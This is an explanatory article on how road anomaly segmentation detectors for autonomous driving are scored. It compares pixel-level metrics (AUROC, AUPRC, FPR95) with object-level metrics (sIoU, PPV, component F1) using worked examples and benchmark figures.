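# Pixel-level and object-level metrics in road anomaly segmentation

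## What does a road anomaly detector produce, and in what two ways is it scored?

Road anomaly segmentation is the computer-vision task of marking the pixels in a car's camera image that show something the driving system was never trained to recognise, such as lost cargo, a deer or a tree stump. The task grew out of a weakness in ordinary semantic segmentation, where a neural network assigns every pixel to a class from a closed list. Most networks in this field are trained on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. Sheep are not among these classes, so the network will label a sheep as one of the 19, often with high confidence, and the software that plans the car's path then works from the wrong label.

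*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomaly strictly, as an object that fits none of the classes in the training data. A car in a colour absent from the training images does not qualify, because it is still a car. The benchmark of the same name also has a track for obstacles, meaning any object on the drivable road, whether or not its class is known. The borders between classes are fuzzy. A rickshaw might or might not count as a car, but a driver has to avoid it either way.

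### From camera frame to components

A road anomaly detector takes in an image and returns a score map, a grid with one number per pixel, where higher numbers mean an anomaly is more likely. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, write the score map as a function s that turns an image x of H by W pixels into H × W real numbers. Images in RoadObstacle21, the test set of the obstacle track, measure 1920 by 1080 pixels according to the download page *Datasets*, so each score map contains 2,073,600 numbers.

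Detectors compute anomaly scores in different ways. A common baseline, maximum softmax, takes the class probabilities the segmentation network already computes and subtracts the highest one from 1. If the network gives a pixel a 97% probability of being road, the anomaly score is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03; if the likeliest class reaches only 30%, the score is 0.70. This method is weak in cases like the sheep, where a confident wrong label produces a low score. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, PixOOD, which cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, compares each patch with stored prototypes of every known class, and gives a high score where the patch doesn't plausibly belong to any of them.

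PixOOD's scores lie between 0 and 1. Other detectors use scales with no upper limit, so a score of 0.7 from one detector can't be compared with a 0.7 from another. The scores matter only for how they rank pixels within one detector's output, where anomalous pixels should score higher than normal ones.

Someone has to pick a pixel threshold (δ) and label every pixel that scores above it anomalous, which turns the score map into a mask of ones and zeros. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) describes this mask as the whole output of anomaly segmentation. It marks each pixel as known or unknown but does not separate one object from another.

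The last step groups anomalous pixels into connected components, which roughly correspond to objects. Chan and colleagues join any two anomalous pixels that touch, even at a corner, so each pixel has eight possible neighbours. They do this for both the annotators' labels and the detector's mask, which gives a set of true components and a set of predicted ones.

A component does not always correspond to one object. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cows and sheep standing in a group. Where the animals overlap in the image, a mask shows a single region and not how many animals are in it. Conversely, a signpost in front of a single cow can split it into two components. Researchers disagree on how much this matters. Chan and colleagues argued that a self-driving car needs to know where the anomalous regions are more than how many objects they contain. Nekrasov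 and colleagues argue that navigation and planning need to distinguish individuals, because each animal may move on its own. Sodano and colleagues take a middle position, accepting that a plain mask may be enough to trigger a stop.

### Ground truth and void regions

Scoring a mask requires ground truth, the labels that human annotators make by outlining every anomaly in the test images. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, at least three people reviewed each labelled image. The organisers keep the test labels private, so research groups submit their predictions for scoring and cannot tune a detector to the labels.

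Comparing the mask with the ground truth sorts the pixels into four groups. An anomalous pixel is a true positive if it is inside the mask and a false negative if it is outside. A normal pixel is a false positive if it is inside the mask and a true negative if it is outside. Most of these terms also apply to components. A missed component is a false negative, and a predicted one that matches no real anomaly is a false positive. Component scores have no true negatives, because there is no way to count absent objects that the detector correctly did not report.

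Annotators mark pixels that they assign to neither class as void, and the evaluation ignores them. In RoadAnomaly21, the test set of the anomaly track, the void regions are small and cover mountains or water in the background, street lights, and places where the annotators could not tell. In RoadObstacle21, everything off the road is void. Nekrasov and colleagues point out that this includes real anomalies, so a deer is scored only when it is on the road. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar and colleagues (2025) kept unfamiliar objects within two metres of the road and marked as void those farther away or unlikely to affect a vehicle.

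The choice of which pixels to score has large effects, and de Martino and colleagues measured one of them. They ran the detector PixOOD on the full test split of LostAndFound, which has 1,203 images of small obstacles on German streets. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) lists the dataset's background labels as the drivable area, the area outside the region of interest, and the camera car itself. De Martino and colleagues scored the detector once in the usual way, counting only the road region, and once over the full frame.

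Changing only which pixels were scored lowered the same detector's average precision, a pixel score on which 100% is perfect, from 87.46% to 0.20%. It also raised FPR95, the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold that finds 95% of the anomalous ones, from 1.81% to 70.49%. The FPR95 threshold was the same in both runs because it depends only on the obstacle pixels.

The full-frame figures probably make the detector look somewhat worse than it is. Chan and colleagues note that LostAndFound annotates only the road surface and the anomalies on it, so an unfamiliar object on the sidewalk would count as a false alarm. But such objects cannot fill 70% of a street scene, so most of what this detector flagged off the road was ordinary street. The standard protocol excludes all of it from scoring.

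### Pooled pixels and counted regions

Pixel-level and object-level metrics both start from the score map but use it differently. Pixel-level metrics treat the test set as one large sample of pixels. Shoeb and colleagues describe collecting the predictions and labels from all test images and computing each metric once over the whole collection. This gives every pixel the same weight, whereas scoring each image separately and averaging the results would give every image the same weight. Pooling also compares pixels across images, so it penalizes a detector that gives higher anomaly scores to wet asphalt than to dry. Such a detector would also do worse in a car that uses one fixed threshold.

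The 327 images in RoadObstacle21 contain about 678 million pixels. About 61% of these are void, which leaves roughly 266 million in the pool, and only about 0.8 million of those show an obstacle. Each obstacle counts toward the score in proportion to its area. The largest covers 77,435 pixels, nearly a tenth of all obstacle pixels, while the smallest covers 18, or about 1/45,000 of the total.

Component scores are computed from the mask and count regions. A true component counts as found if its overlap with the prediction exceeds a threshold τ, and as missed otherwise. A predicted component counts as false if too little of it is truly anomalous. In RoadObstacle21, the 77,435-pixel obstacle and the 18-pixel obstacle each count as one component out of 388.

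Unlike component scores, the main pixel scores also do not require anyone to choose a pixel threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, which many papers call average precision or AP) and AUROC are computed over all thresholds, and FPR95 uses the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. Components can be identified only after someone has chosen a threshold, so every component score depends on both the detector and that choice.

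### The three test sets

Most of the numbers used to compare pixel-level and object-level metrics come from three test sets. Chan and colleagues give the following figures for them. The void share is what remains after subtracting the shares of anomalous and normal pixels.

| Test set | Images | Components | Anomalous pixels | Normal pixels | Void pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 4% |
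| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 61% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 1,709 | 0.12% | 15.31% | 85% |

RoadAnomaly21 consists of photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with anomalies anywhere in the frame. Animals dominate: 59 of the 100 images contain no other kind of anomaly. Sizes run from 122 pixels to 883,319, the latter more than a third of its image, so in a pixel score the largest component weighs as much as 7,240 of the smallest. The average component covers 4.12% of its image with a standard deviation of 7.29%, the mark of a set in which a few huge regions sit beside many modest ones. (The size analysis in the same paper counts 259 components instead of 262, a discrepancy too small to affect any comparison.)

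For RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues placed 31 types of objects, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Components range from 18 to 77,435 pixels and cover 0.10% of the image on average. Some publications, including one by Nekrasov and colleagues, give the size of this set as 412 images because they count 85 additional images taken at night or in extreme weather, which Chan and colleagues left out of their main experiments.

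LostAndFound-NoKnown is a filtered version of the LostAndFound test split. The original annotators had marked children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan and colleagues removed the affected images and some invalid annotations, which cut the set from 1,203 images to 1,043 and from 1,864 components to 1,709. The images come from densely sampled video. One sequence contributes 18 nearly identical frames, so an object that appears in all of them counts 18 times, rather than once, in the object-level score.

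Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels in both RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown. When void regions are excluded, their share rises to about 0.3% in RoadObstacle21 and 0.8% in LostAndFound-NoKnown, compared with about 14% for anomalies in RoadAnomaly21. The same rate of false alarms per normal pixel therefore produces many more false alarms for each true detection on the obstacle track than on the anomaly track.

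### Why count regions at all

Before 2021, a research group could report only pixel scores. Chan and colleagues added component scores to their benchmark because pixel scores may give little weight to small anomalies, while a car has to detect every anomalous region, whatever its size. Shoeb and colleagues gave the same reason four years later. Chan and colleagues decided against the standard object-detection measures because they considered individual objects irrelevant to finding anomalous regions.

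Distance strengthens the argument. An obstacle can cover few pixels because it is small or because it is far away, and Nekrasov and colleagues stress that detecting obstacles at a distance gives the system time to react. A pixel score gives the same crate more weight as the car approaches it, and the least weight when it is far away and braking would be easiest.

Both pixel and component metrics remain in use, but comparisons of recent detectors must often rely on pixel scores alone. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports both kinds and adds a third group for video. For accuracy, de Martino and colleagues report only two pixel scores, average precision and FPR95. The table of SegmentMeIfYouCan results in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also gives only pixel scores.

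Pixel-level and object-level scores can differ widely. Suppose a test set contains one cow of 50,000 pixels and ten boxes of 200 pixels each, all well apart, which makes eleven components and 52,000 anomalous pixels. A detector that marks the whole cow and none of the boxes has a pixel recall, the share of anomalous pixels found, of 50,000 out of 52,000, or 96%. Its object recall is 1 in 11, or 9%. A second detector that marks all ten boxes and misses the cow has a pixel recall of 4% and an object recall of 10 in 11, or 91%.

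## What do AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve and FPR95 measure?

Suppose the pooled test set holds P anomalous and N normal pixels. At a pixel threshold δ, the detector produces TP(δ) true positives and FP(δ) false positives. Chan and colleagues compute their pixel scores from three ratios of these counts:

- recall(δ) = TP(δ) / P, the share of anomalous pixels that the detector finds, also known as the true positive rate
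- false positive rate(δ) = FP(δ) / N, the share of normal pixels that it wrongly flags
- precision(δ) = TP(δ) / (TP(δ) + FP(δ)), the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision combines counts from both classes. If the test set had twice as much ordinary road, recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, but precision would fall because there would be twice as many false positives and the same number of true positives.

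The detector flags nothing when δ is above the highest score. As δ falls, recall and the false positive rate rise from 0 to 1 and never decrease. Precision can rise or fall at each step. When the detector flags every pixel, precision equals P / (P + N), the share of anomalous pixels in the pool.

### Three scores from one ranking

Ten pixels are enough to derive all three scores. Sort them from the highest anomaly score to the lowest and write A for an anomalous pixel and N for a normal one:

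A N A N N A N N N N

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Here the first A outranks all seven normal pixels, the second outranks six and the third outranks four. The anomalous pixel therefore scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 81%.

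We can calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) from the same row. Recall rises only when the threshold passes an A, so the area is the average of the precisions at those points. These precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 72%.

Shoeb and colleagues compute FPR95 as the lowest false positive rate among all thresholds with a recall of at least 95%. With only three anomalous pixels, the detector has to find all three to reach that recall. By then it has also flagged three of the seven normal pixels, so FPR95 is 43%.

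In the row, a normal pixel ranks directly above an anomalous one twice, at positions 2 and 3 and at positions 5 and 6. Swapping either pair improves the detector, but the two swaps affect the scores differently.

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0% | 72.2% | 42.9% |
| Positions 2 and 3 swapped | 85.7% | 83.3% | 42.9% |
| Positions 5 and 6 swapped | 85.7% | 75.6% | 28.6% |

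McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the first two columns always behave this way. Fixing any such adjacent error raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC gains more the higher up the error sits. They get there by rewriting both areas as averages over thresholds placed at the scores of the anomalous pixels:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

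AUPRC = 1 − (share of normal pixels) × average of (FPR / firing rate)

The firing rate is the share of all pixels that score above the threshold. It is tiny at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives each false alarm there a large weight.

FPR95 depends on a single threshold in the sweep. It does not change with how the detector ranks the pixels above that threshold or how low it scores the remaining 5% of anomalous pixels.

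All three scores depend only on how the detector ranks the pixels, not on where the flagged pixels are in the image. Three thousand false-positive pixels count the same whether they form a single false obstacle or small specks scattered across the road.

### What rarity does to the numbers

A detector that scores pixels at random has an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95% on any test set, but its AUPRC varies with the test set. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that the baseline of a precision-recall curve is P / (P + N), the share of positives in the data. This baseline is about 14.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

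AUPRC values from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. An ensemble of segmentation networks tested by Chan and colleagues has an AUPRC of 17.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and only 1.1% on RoadObstacle21. Relative to chance, however, it does better on RoadObstacle21, where its AUPRC is 3.6 times the random level, compared with 1.2 times on RoadAnomaly21. Its FPR95 is also better on RoadObstacle21, at 77.2% compared with a near-random 91.1% on RoadAnomaly21.

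A low false positive rate can also be misleading when anomalies are rare. In RoadObstacle21, every million image pixels include on average 1,200 obstacle pixels and 390,800 road pixels, and the rest are void. Maximized entropy, a method that retrains the segmentation network to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects, has an FPR95 of 0.8% on this set. At the threshold where it finds 95% of the obstacle pixels (1,140), it also wrongly flags 0.8% of the road pixels (about 3,126). Its precision is therefore 27%, because only 1,140 of the 4,266 flagged pixels belong to obstacles.

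The survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists another detector, RbA, with an FPR95 of 0.08%. The same calculation gives 313 false pixels and a precision of 78%. Most of the previous detector's alarm pixels are false, even though its FPR95 is less than one percentage point higher than RbA's.

On RoadAnomaly21, a detector with the same FPR95 of 0.8% would still have a precision of 95%. Of every million image pixels, 138,300 are anomalous and 821,700 are normal, so the detector would correctly flag 131,385 pixels and wrongly flag 6,574.

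AUPRC is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. On RoadObstacle21, maximized entropy has an AUPRC of 85.1% but a precision of only 27% at 95% recall. Its precision must be far higher over most of the recall range and drop steeply at high recall.

### AUROC close to its ceiling

*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports all three scores on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a set of relabelled LostAndFound images in which anomalies can appear anywhere in the frame. PEBAL and RPL are earlier detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar objects. OoDDINO adds an object detector to RPL. SML rescales the raw class outputs of an ordinary segmentation network.

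| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.82% | 40.34% | 10.36% |
| SML | 94.97% | 22.74% | 33.49% |
| PEBAL | 98.96% | 58.81% | 4.76% |
| RPL | 99.39% | 70.61% | 2.52% |
| OoDDINO | 99.42% | 93.12% | 0.06% |

The last three detectors are within half a point of each other in AUROC but span 34 points in AUPRC. PEBAL's AUROC of 98.96% means that, on average, 1.04% of normal pixels rank above an anomalous pixel. By the proportions Chan and colleagues give for this test set, that is about 8,400 normal pixels per million image pixels, compared with a total of 2,300 anomalous pixels per million.

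The step from RPL to OoDDINO is stranger, because AUPRC rises by 22.5 points and AUROC by only 0.03. OoDDINO's FPR95 is 0.06%, so for at least 95% of the anomalous pixels, no more than about 0.06% of the normal pixels score higher. These anomalous pixels can account for only about a tenth of OoDDINO's shortfall from a perfect AUROC. The rest comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels, which on average must rank below more than 10% of the normal pixels. Their low ranking reduces AUROC but has no effect on FPR95 and little effect on AUPRC.

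AUROC can also rank two methods in the opposite order from AUPRC and FPR95. SML's AUROC is four points higher than that of maximum softmax, but its AUPRC is little more than half as high and its FPR95 is three times as high.

### Is AUPRC the better score when anomalies are rare?

Most researchers in the field prefer AUPRC to AUROC. Chan and colleagues made it their main pixel score because it emphasises the rarer class, and Shoeb and colleagues prefer it for similar reasons.

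Saito and Rehmsmeier support this view with a small example. They apply a classifier to two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives, the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. In both sets it finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives, so accuracy is 60% and the results fall on the same point of the ROC plot. But precision is 6 out of 10 in the balanced set and 3 out of 9 in the other. The ROC plot does not show this difference, which anyone acting on an alarm needs to know.

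McDermott and colleagues accept that precision is useful to know, but reject the claim that AUPRC is generally the better score for comparing models on imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only work that does not make the claim. The source cited most often argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, which is a weaker claim than one about the area under it.

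Their main argument rests on the two formulas above. For a given detector and test set, every point on one curve fixes a point on the other, as Saito and Rehmsmeier also note. The two areas differ in how much weight they put on errors at high and low scores, and whether high-score errors deserve more weight depends on what the detector is for. McDermott and colleagues also dismiss the complaint that AUROC values are misleadingly high, because a comparison only requires that the better model get the higher value. The table partly supports this point. From PEBAL to RPL, the AUROC shortfall drops from 1.04% to 0.61%, a reduction of two fifths, and both areas rank the two detectors in the same order.

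They recommend AUROC when misses are a serious problem, as in early cancer screening, and AUPRC when false alarms are, as in choosing which molecules to send to expensive trials. A missed obstacle can kill someone, so their rule seems to favour AUROC for detecting road obstacles.

I doubt that conclusion holds for detectors like these, because a car could use only a small range of thresholds. At a false positive rate of 10%, a detector on RoadObstacle21 wrongly flags 39,080 road pixels per million image pixels while finding at most 1,200 obstacle pixels, and a car's planner could not use such a map. The usable thresholds probably lie below a false positive rate of 1%, which is one hundredth of the width of the ROC plot. AUPRC gives this range much more weight, but it rises most when errors are corrected among the highest scores, where the obstacle pixels are already easy to find. Neither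 area specifically measures high recall with few false alarms, which is what a car needs.

McDermott and colleagues also object to using AUPRC on test sets that mix groups with different shares of positives. They proved that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group with more positives. In a simulation, they gave one group 5% positives and the other 1%, then repeatedly made whichever correction raised the chosen score most. Choosing corrections by AUPRC improved the 5% group faster, while choosing them by AUROC improved both groups together. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and appeared mainly where the groups differed most.

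Road images are mixed in a similar way, since a frame with a nearby obstacle contains many more anomalous pixels than a frame with a distant one. The proof assumes that the scores in the poorer group are accurate probabilities. Anomaly scores usually are not, so the proof is only a reason for caution when applied to road scenes.

### How FPR95 can collapse

Chan and colleagues report FPR95 alongside AUPRC to cover safety, because it measures the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous when 95% of anomalous pixels are detected. Its weakness is that the recall target is fixed.

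A detector that ranks 96% of the obstacle pixels above all road pixels and the other 4% below them reaches 95% recall without any false alarms, so its FPR95 is 0%. If a second detector ranks only 94% above all road pixels and the other 6% below them, its threshold has to fall below the scores of all road pixels to reach 95% recall, so its FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC and AUPRC of the two detectors differ by only about two points.

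Road inpainting had a similar result on the RoadObstacle21 validation set, which has 30 images and 45 obstacles. The method erases patches of road, fills them in with synthetic road, and compares the result with the original image. Of the eleven detectors that Chan and colleagues tested, it had the second-best AUPRC (90.4%) and the worst FPR95 (98.9%). The ensemble had almost the same FPR95 (98.3%) but an AUPRC of only 4.7%. FPR95 alone would therefore not show that road inpainting ranks most obstacle pixels correctly while the ensemble ranks hardly any correctly.

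The two road inpainting scores together show roughly what share of obstacle pixels caused the high FPR95. Obstacle pixels at the very bottom of the ranking add almost nothing to AUPRC, so a value of 90.4% means that about 90% of obstacle pixels rank well. The FPR95 means that more than 5% rank below nearly all of the road. Between 5% and about 10% of obstacle pixels therefore rank that low, and one large obstacle could account for them in such a small set.

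The problem is milder on the larger sets but persists. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, road inpainting has the highest AUPRC in the same experiments, 83.0%. Maximum softmax has an AUPRC of 30.1% but a better FPR95, 33.2% compared with 35.7% for road inpainting. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the LR method has an FPR95 of 100% on that set with an AUPRC of 83.70%.

Identical scores can produce such a result. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe classifiers that filter out some cases beforehand and give them all the same default value. If a road detector assigns zero to 99% of the road pixels and 10% of the obstacle pixels, no threshold can separate these pixels. Lowering the threshold to zero therefore raises recall from 90% to 100% and the false positive rate from 1% to 100%. FPR95 is then 100% by Shoeb and colleagues' definition, but software that draws a straight line between the two points on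 the ROC curve would report about 50%.

A very high FPR95 means that more than 5% of the obstacle pixels can't be detected without lowering the threshold so far that false positives become intolerable. It doesn't measure how well the detector performs on the other obstacle pixels, so AUPRC is needed as well.

### How papers from 2026 use the scores

In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) still give the usual reasons for their choice of metrics. They use AUPRC to deal with class imbalance and FPR95 to measure safety, and add AUROC on some test sets. Their detector, LARAD, looks for objects that are out of place in the layout of a street. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it has a better AUPRC than RbA (77.81% against 70.81%) but a worse FPR95 (11.58% against 6.30%) and AUROC (97.28% against 98.62%). When they discuss this test set, Mu and colleagues compare the two detectors only by AUPRC.

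Their table also gives RbA an FPR95 of 0.50% on the obstacle track, where Shoeb and colleagues report 0.08%. At RoadObstacle21's class proportions, the first figure would give a precision of 37% at 95% recall and the second 78%, so small differences in FPR95 can matter a great deal when the values are this low.

In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) apply the same scores to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points instead of an image. Their test data contain 193,879,969 points from 1,960 scans, and 87,499 of the points are anomalous, about one in 2,200. ReinSeg, which adds camera images to a lidar detector called LIDO, has an AUROC of 97.24%, and an earlier detector, REL, has 97.12%. Their FPR95 values are also close, at 10.61% and 11.60%, but ReinSeg's AUPRC is 35.67% and REL's is 10.68%.

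Zhang and colleagues name AUPRC as their primary score, but they also considered FPR95 when choosing a design. They rejected a variant that also retrained the LIDO components because its FPR95 was 51.81%, even though its AUPRC, 39.98%, was higher than ReinSeg's. Another variant, which matched image features to lidar points by camera geometry, had a slightly better FPR95 (9.96%) and AUROC than ReinSeg, but they chose ReinSeg because its AUPRC was about four points higher.

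At 95% recall, the level at which FPR95 is measured, LIDO wrongly flags 67.54 million normal points and ReinSeg 20.55 million. Over the 1,960 scans, ReinSeg averages about 10,500 false points and 42 true ones per scan. Its precision is therefore 0.4%, although its FPR95 of 10.61% is the lowest in the comparison with earlier detectors.

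## How do sIoU, PPV and component F1 count found, missed and false objects?

Component scores compare the predicted components in a detector's mask with the true ones. Predictions can spill over an object's edges, split one object into pieces or cover two objects at once, so a benchmark needs rules for how much overlap counts as finding an object and how much stray area makes a prediction false. Chan and colleagues compute sIoU for each true component to decide whether the detector found it, and PPV for each predicted component to decide whether it is a false alarm.

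### From IoU to sIoU

The standard measure of overlap in segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). Take a true component k, and let K̂(k) be the region made up of all predicted components that share at least one pixel with it. With vertical bars standing for a number of pixels,

IoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |k ∪ K̂(k)|

The numerator is the number of pixels of k that the detector found. The denominator adds the pixels of k that the detector missed and the pixels of K̂(k) outside k. IoU is 1 when the prediction and object match exactly and 0 when no prediction overlaps the object.

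If one prediction covers both an object k and another object close to it, the pixels on the second object are correct, but they lower the IoU of k because they lie outside it. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangular prediction that covers one target half its size, which gives an IoU of 0.50. If other targets fill the rest of the rectangle, the IoU is still 0.50, although nearly every predicted pixel is now correct.

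Their adjusted measure, sIoU, therefore leaves a set A(k) out of the denominator. A(k) consists of all pixels that belong to true components other than k:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

With the single target, the rectangle's sIoU is also 0.50, but filling the other half raises it to 0.99. It stays just below 1 because the rectangle also covers the gap of at least one normal pixel between separate components.

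Removing A(k) can only shrink the denominator, so sIoU is never lower than IoU. The two are equal when no prediction that overlaps k also overlaps another object.

sIoU leaves other objects' pixels out of the union, but still counts any road the prediction covers between them. Suppose one prediction covers two boxes of 200 pixels each and 300 pixels of road between them. Each box has an IoU of 200/700, or 0.29, and an sIoU of 200/500, or 0.40. If an object needs an sIoU above 0.5 to count as found, both boxes count as missed, even though the detector marked all their pixels.

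*Mask2Anomaly* (2023), which introduces the detector of the same name, prints the sIoU formula with an intersection in the denominator instead of the union. Taken literally, this formula gives a perfect score to every object that a prediction overlaps, even by a single pixel. It is therefore safer to check the formula in more than one paper before implementing sIoU.

### An adjustment borrowed from error prediction

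The idea behind sIoU comes from research on a different problem, estimating which segments in a network's output are wrong when no ground truth is available, as in a moving car. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) collected quantities for each predicted segment, such as its size and the network's average uncertainty inside it. They then fitted regression models that use these quantities to estimate whether the segment overlaps a true region of the same class, and by how much.

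Fitting and testing the models required each predicted segment's actual overlap with the ground truth. On the 500 Cityscapes validation images, the stronger of the two networks produced 45,194 segments, excluding those too thin to have an interior. A quarter of these (11,331) did not overlap any true region of the predicted class.

Ordinary IoU was misleading for many of the others. In one street scene, the network's prediction of a traffic light cuts the predicted vegetation in two. The small piece to the left of the light is correct, but its IoU is very low because most of the true vegetation lies outside it. Rottmann and colleagues therefore adjusted IoU so that its denominator leaves out any part of the true region that other predicted segments cover. The adjusted values were also slightly easier to estimate. For the stronger network, the regression explained 75.0% of the variance in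 adjusted IoU and 72.8% in ordinary IoU on validation data.

Chan and colleagues compute sIoU for true components instead of predicted ones, and they remove other true components instead of other predictions. This change is essential for a safety benchmark because an obstacle that the detector misses completely has no predicted segment, so an average over predicted segments would not include it.

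### Counting objects and counting predictions

False alarms have the opposite problem. A prediction on empty road touches no true component, so it does not enter any object's sIoU. PPV, short for positive predictive value, covers this case. For a predicted component k̂, let K(k̂) be all the true components that it touches, taken together. Then

PPV(k̂) = |k̂ ∩ K(k̂)| / |k̂|

PPV is the precision of one predicted component. Rottmann and colleagues considered the same ratio and advised against relying on it alone, because a segment can reach the maximum without matching the true region. For example, a segment of ten pixels in the middle of a cow has a PPV of 100%.

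Two detectors in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues support the warning. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, maximum softmax and maximized entropy have almost the same average PPV, 62.2% and 63.1%, but their average sIoU values are 14.2% and 45.9%. The areas that maximum softmax marks tend to be correct, but they cover little of the obstacles.

An overlap threshold τ turns the two measures into counts:

- a true component with sIoU above τ is a true positive (TP), meaning a found object
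- a true component with sIoU of τ or less is a false negative (FN), meaning a missed object
- a predicted component with PPV of τ or less is a false positive (FP), meaning a false alarm

Component F1 combines them:

F1(τ) = 2·TP(τ) / (2·TP(τ) + FN(τ) + FP(τ))

TP and FN count ground-truth components, whereas FP counts predicted components. TP and FN therefore always add up to the number of ground-truth components, but TP and FP need not add up to the number of predicted components. A predicted component with a PPV above τ is not included in any of the three counts and affects F1 only by raising the sIoU of the ground-truth components it overlaps.

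Object-detection scores usually match each prediction to at most one object and count unmatched predictions and objects as errors. Component F1 has no matching step, so several predictions can together find one object, and one prediction can find several objects.

Under the two tests, an object can be missed with or without a false alarm. Suppose a prediction covers 40% of an object and nothing else. At τ = 0.5, the object counts as missed, but the prediction is not a false alarm. If the prediction covers the same 40% but more than half of the prediction lies on the road, the object still counts as missed and the prediction is also a false alarm.

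No single τ is obviously right, so Chan and colleagues compute F1 at eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and average the results. They took the idea from the COCO object-detection benchmark. An object with an sIoU of 0.25 or less counts as missed at all eleven values. An object with an sIoU above 0.75 counts as found at all eleven, so raising its sIoU from 0.76 to 1 does not by itself increase the average F1.

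### A worked example

Consider three anomalies that stand well apart. A has 10,000 pixels, B has 400 and C has 100. The detector's mask contains four components:

- a large one that covers 8,000 pixels of A and 500 pixels of normal road
- two fragments that lie entirely inside B and cover 150 and 134 of its pixels
- a false blob of 600 pixels on empty road

Nothing in the mask touches C.

| Component | Measure | Calculation | Value | Result at τ = 0.5 |
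|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sIoU | 8,000 / 10,500 | 0.76 | found |
| B | sIoU | 284 / 400 | 0.71 | found |
| C | sIoU | 0 / 100 | 0 | missed |
| Large prediction | PPV | 8,000 / 8,500 | 0.94 | not a false alarm |
| Fragment of 150 pixels | PPV | 150 / 150 | 1 | not a false alarm |
| Fragment of 134 pixels | PPV | 134 / 134 | 1 | not a false alarm |
| False blob | PPV | 0 / 600 | 0 | false alarm |

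With two hits, one miss and one false alarm, F1 at τ = 0.5 is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. It stays the same at every threshold from 0.25 to 0.70, because B's sIoU of 0.71 is just above 0.70. At τ = 0.75, B becomes a miss while A is still a hit, and F1 drops to 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.40. Mean F1, the average of ten values of 0.67 and one of 0.40, is 0.64.

Applying the F1 formula to pixels gives a higher score. The mask covers 8,284 anomalous pixels, misses 2,216 and wrongly includes 1,100 others. Pixel F1 is therefore 16,568 / (16,568 + 2,216 + 1,100), or 0.83. Object A largely determines this score because it supplies 8,000 of the 8,284 correct pixels, whereas in the component count it is one object out of three.

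Under strict pairing, neither of B's two fragments would match it at a threshold of 0.5, because their individual IoU values are 0.38 and 0.34. B would then count as a miss and both fragments as false alarms, so F1 would fall from 0.67 to 2 / (2 + 2 + 3), or 0.29, even though the mask is unchanged.

Benchmark tables usually list average sIoU and average PPV next to mean F1. Here the average sIoU over the three objects is 0.49, and the average PPV over the four predictions is 0.74. A fragmented mask can raise average PPV, as it does here, because each fragment of B adds a PPV of 1 to the average. If the same 284 pixels formed one component, average PPV would be 0.65, while average sIoU and mean F1 would stay the same.

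These averages help explain differences in mean F1. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reproduces the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly-track leaderboard from November 2023. ContMAV, the detector the paper introduces, has an average sIoU of 54.6%, and DenseHybrid, an earlier detector, has 54.2%, but their mean F1 scores are 63.6% and 31.1%. Since the two cover the true anomalies about equally well on average, most of the F1 gap probably comes from false alarms. This is consistent with their average PPV, which is 61.9% for ContMAV and 24.1% for DenseHybrid.

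### Merged objects and fragments

Chan and colleagues show the effect of the adjustment on a real mask in which one prediction covers two neighbouring anomalies. The larger anomaly has an IoU of 68.18% and an sIoU of 87.01%, and the smaller has an IoU of 21.68% and an sIoU of 68.44%. The smaller anomaly would be a miss at all eleven thresholds under ordinary IoU, but is a hit at nine of them under sIoU.

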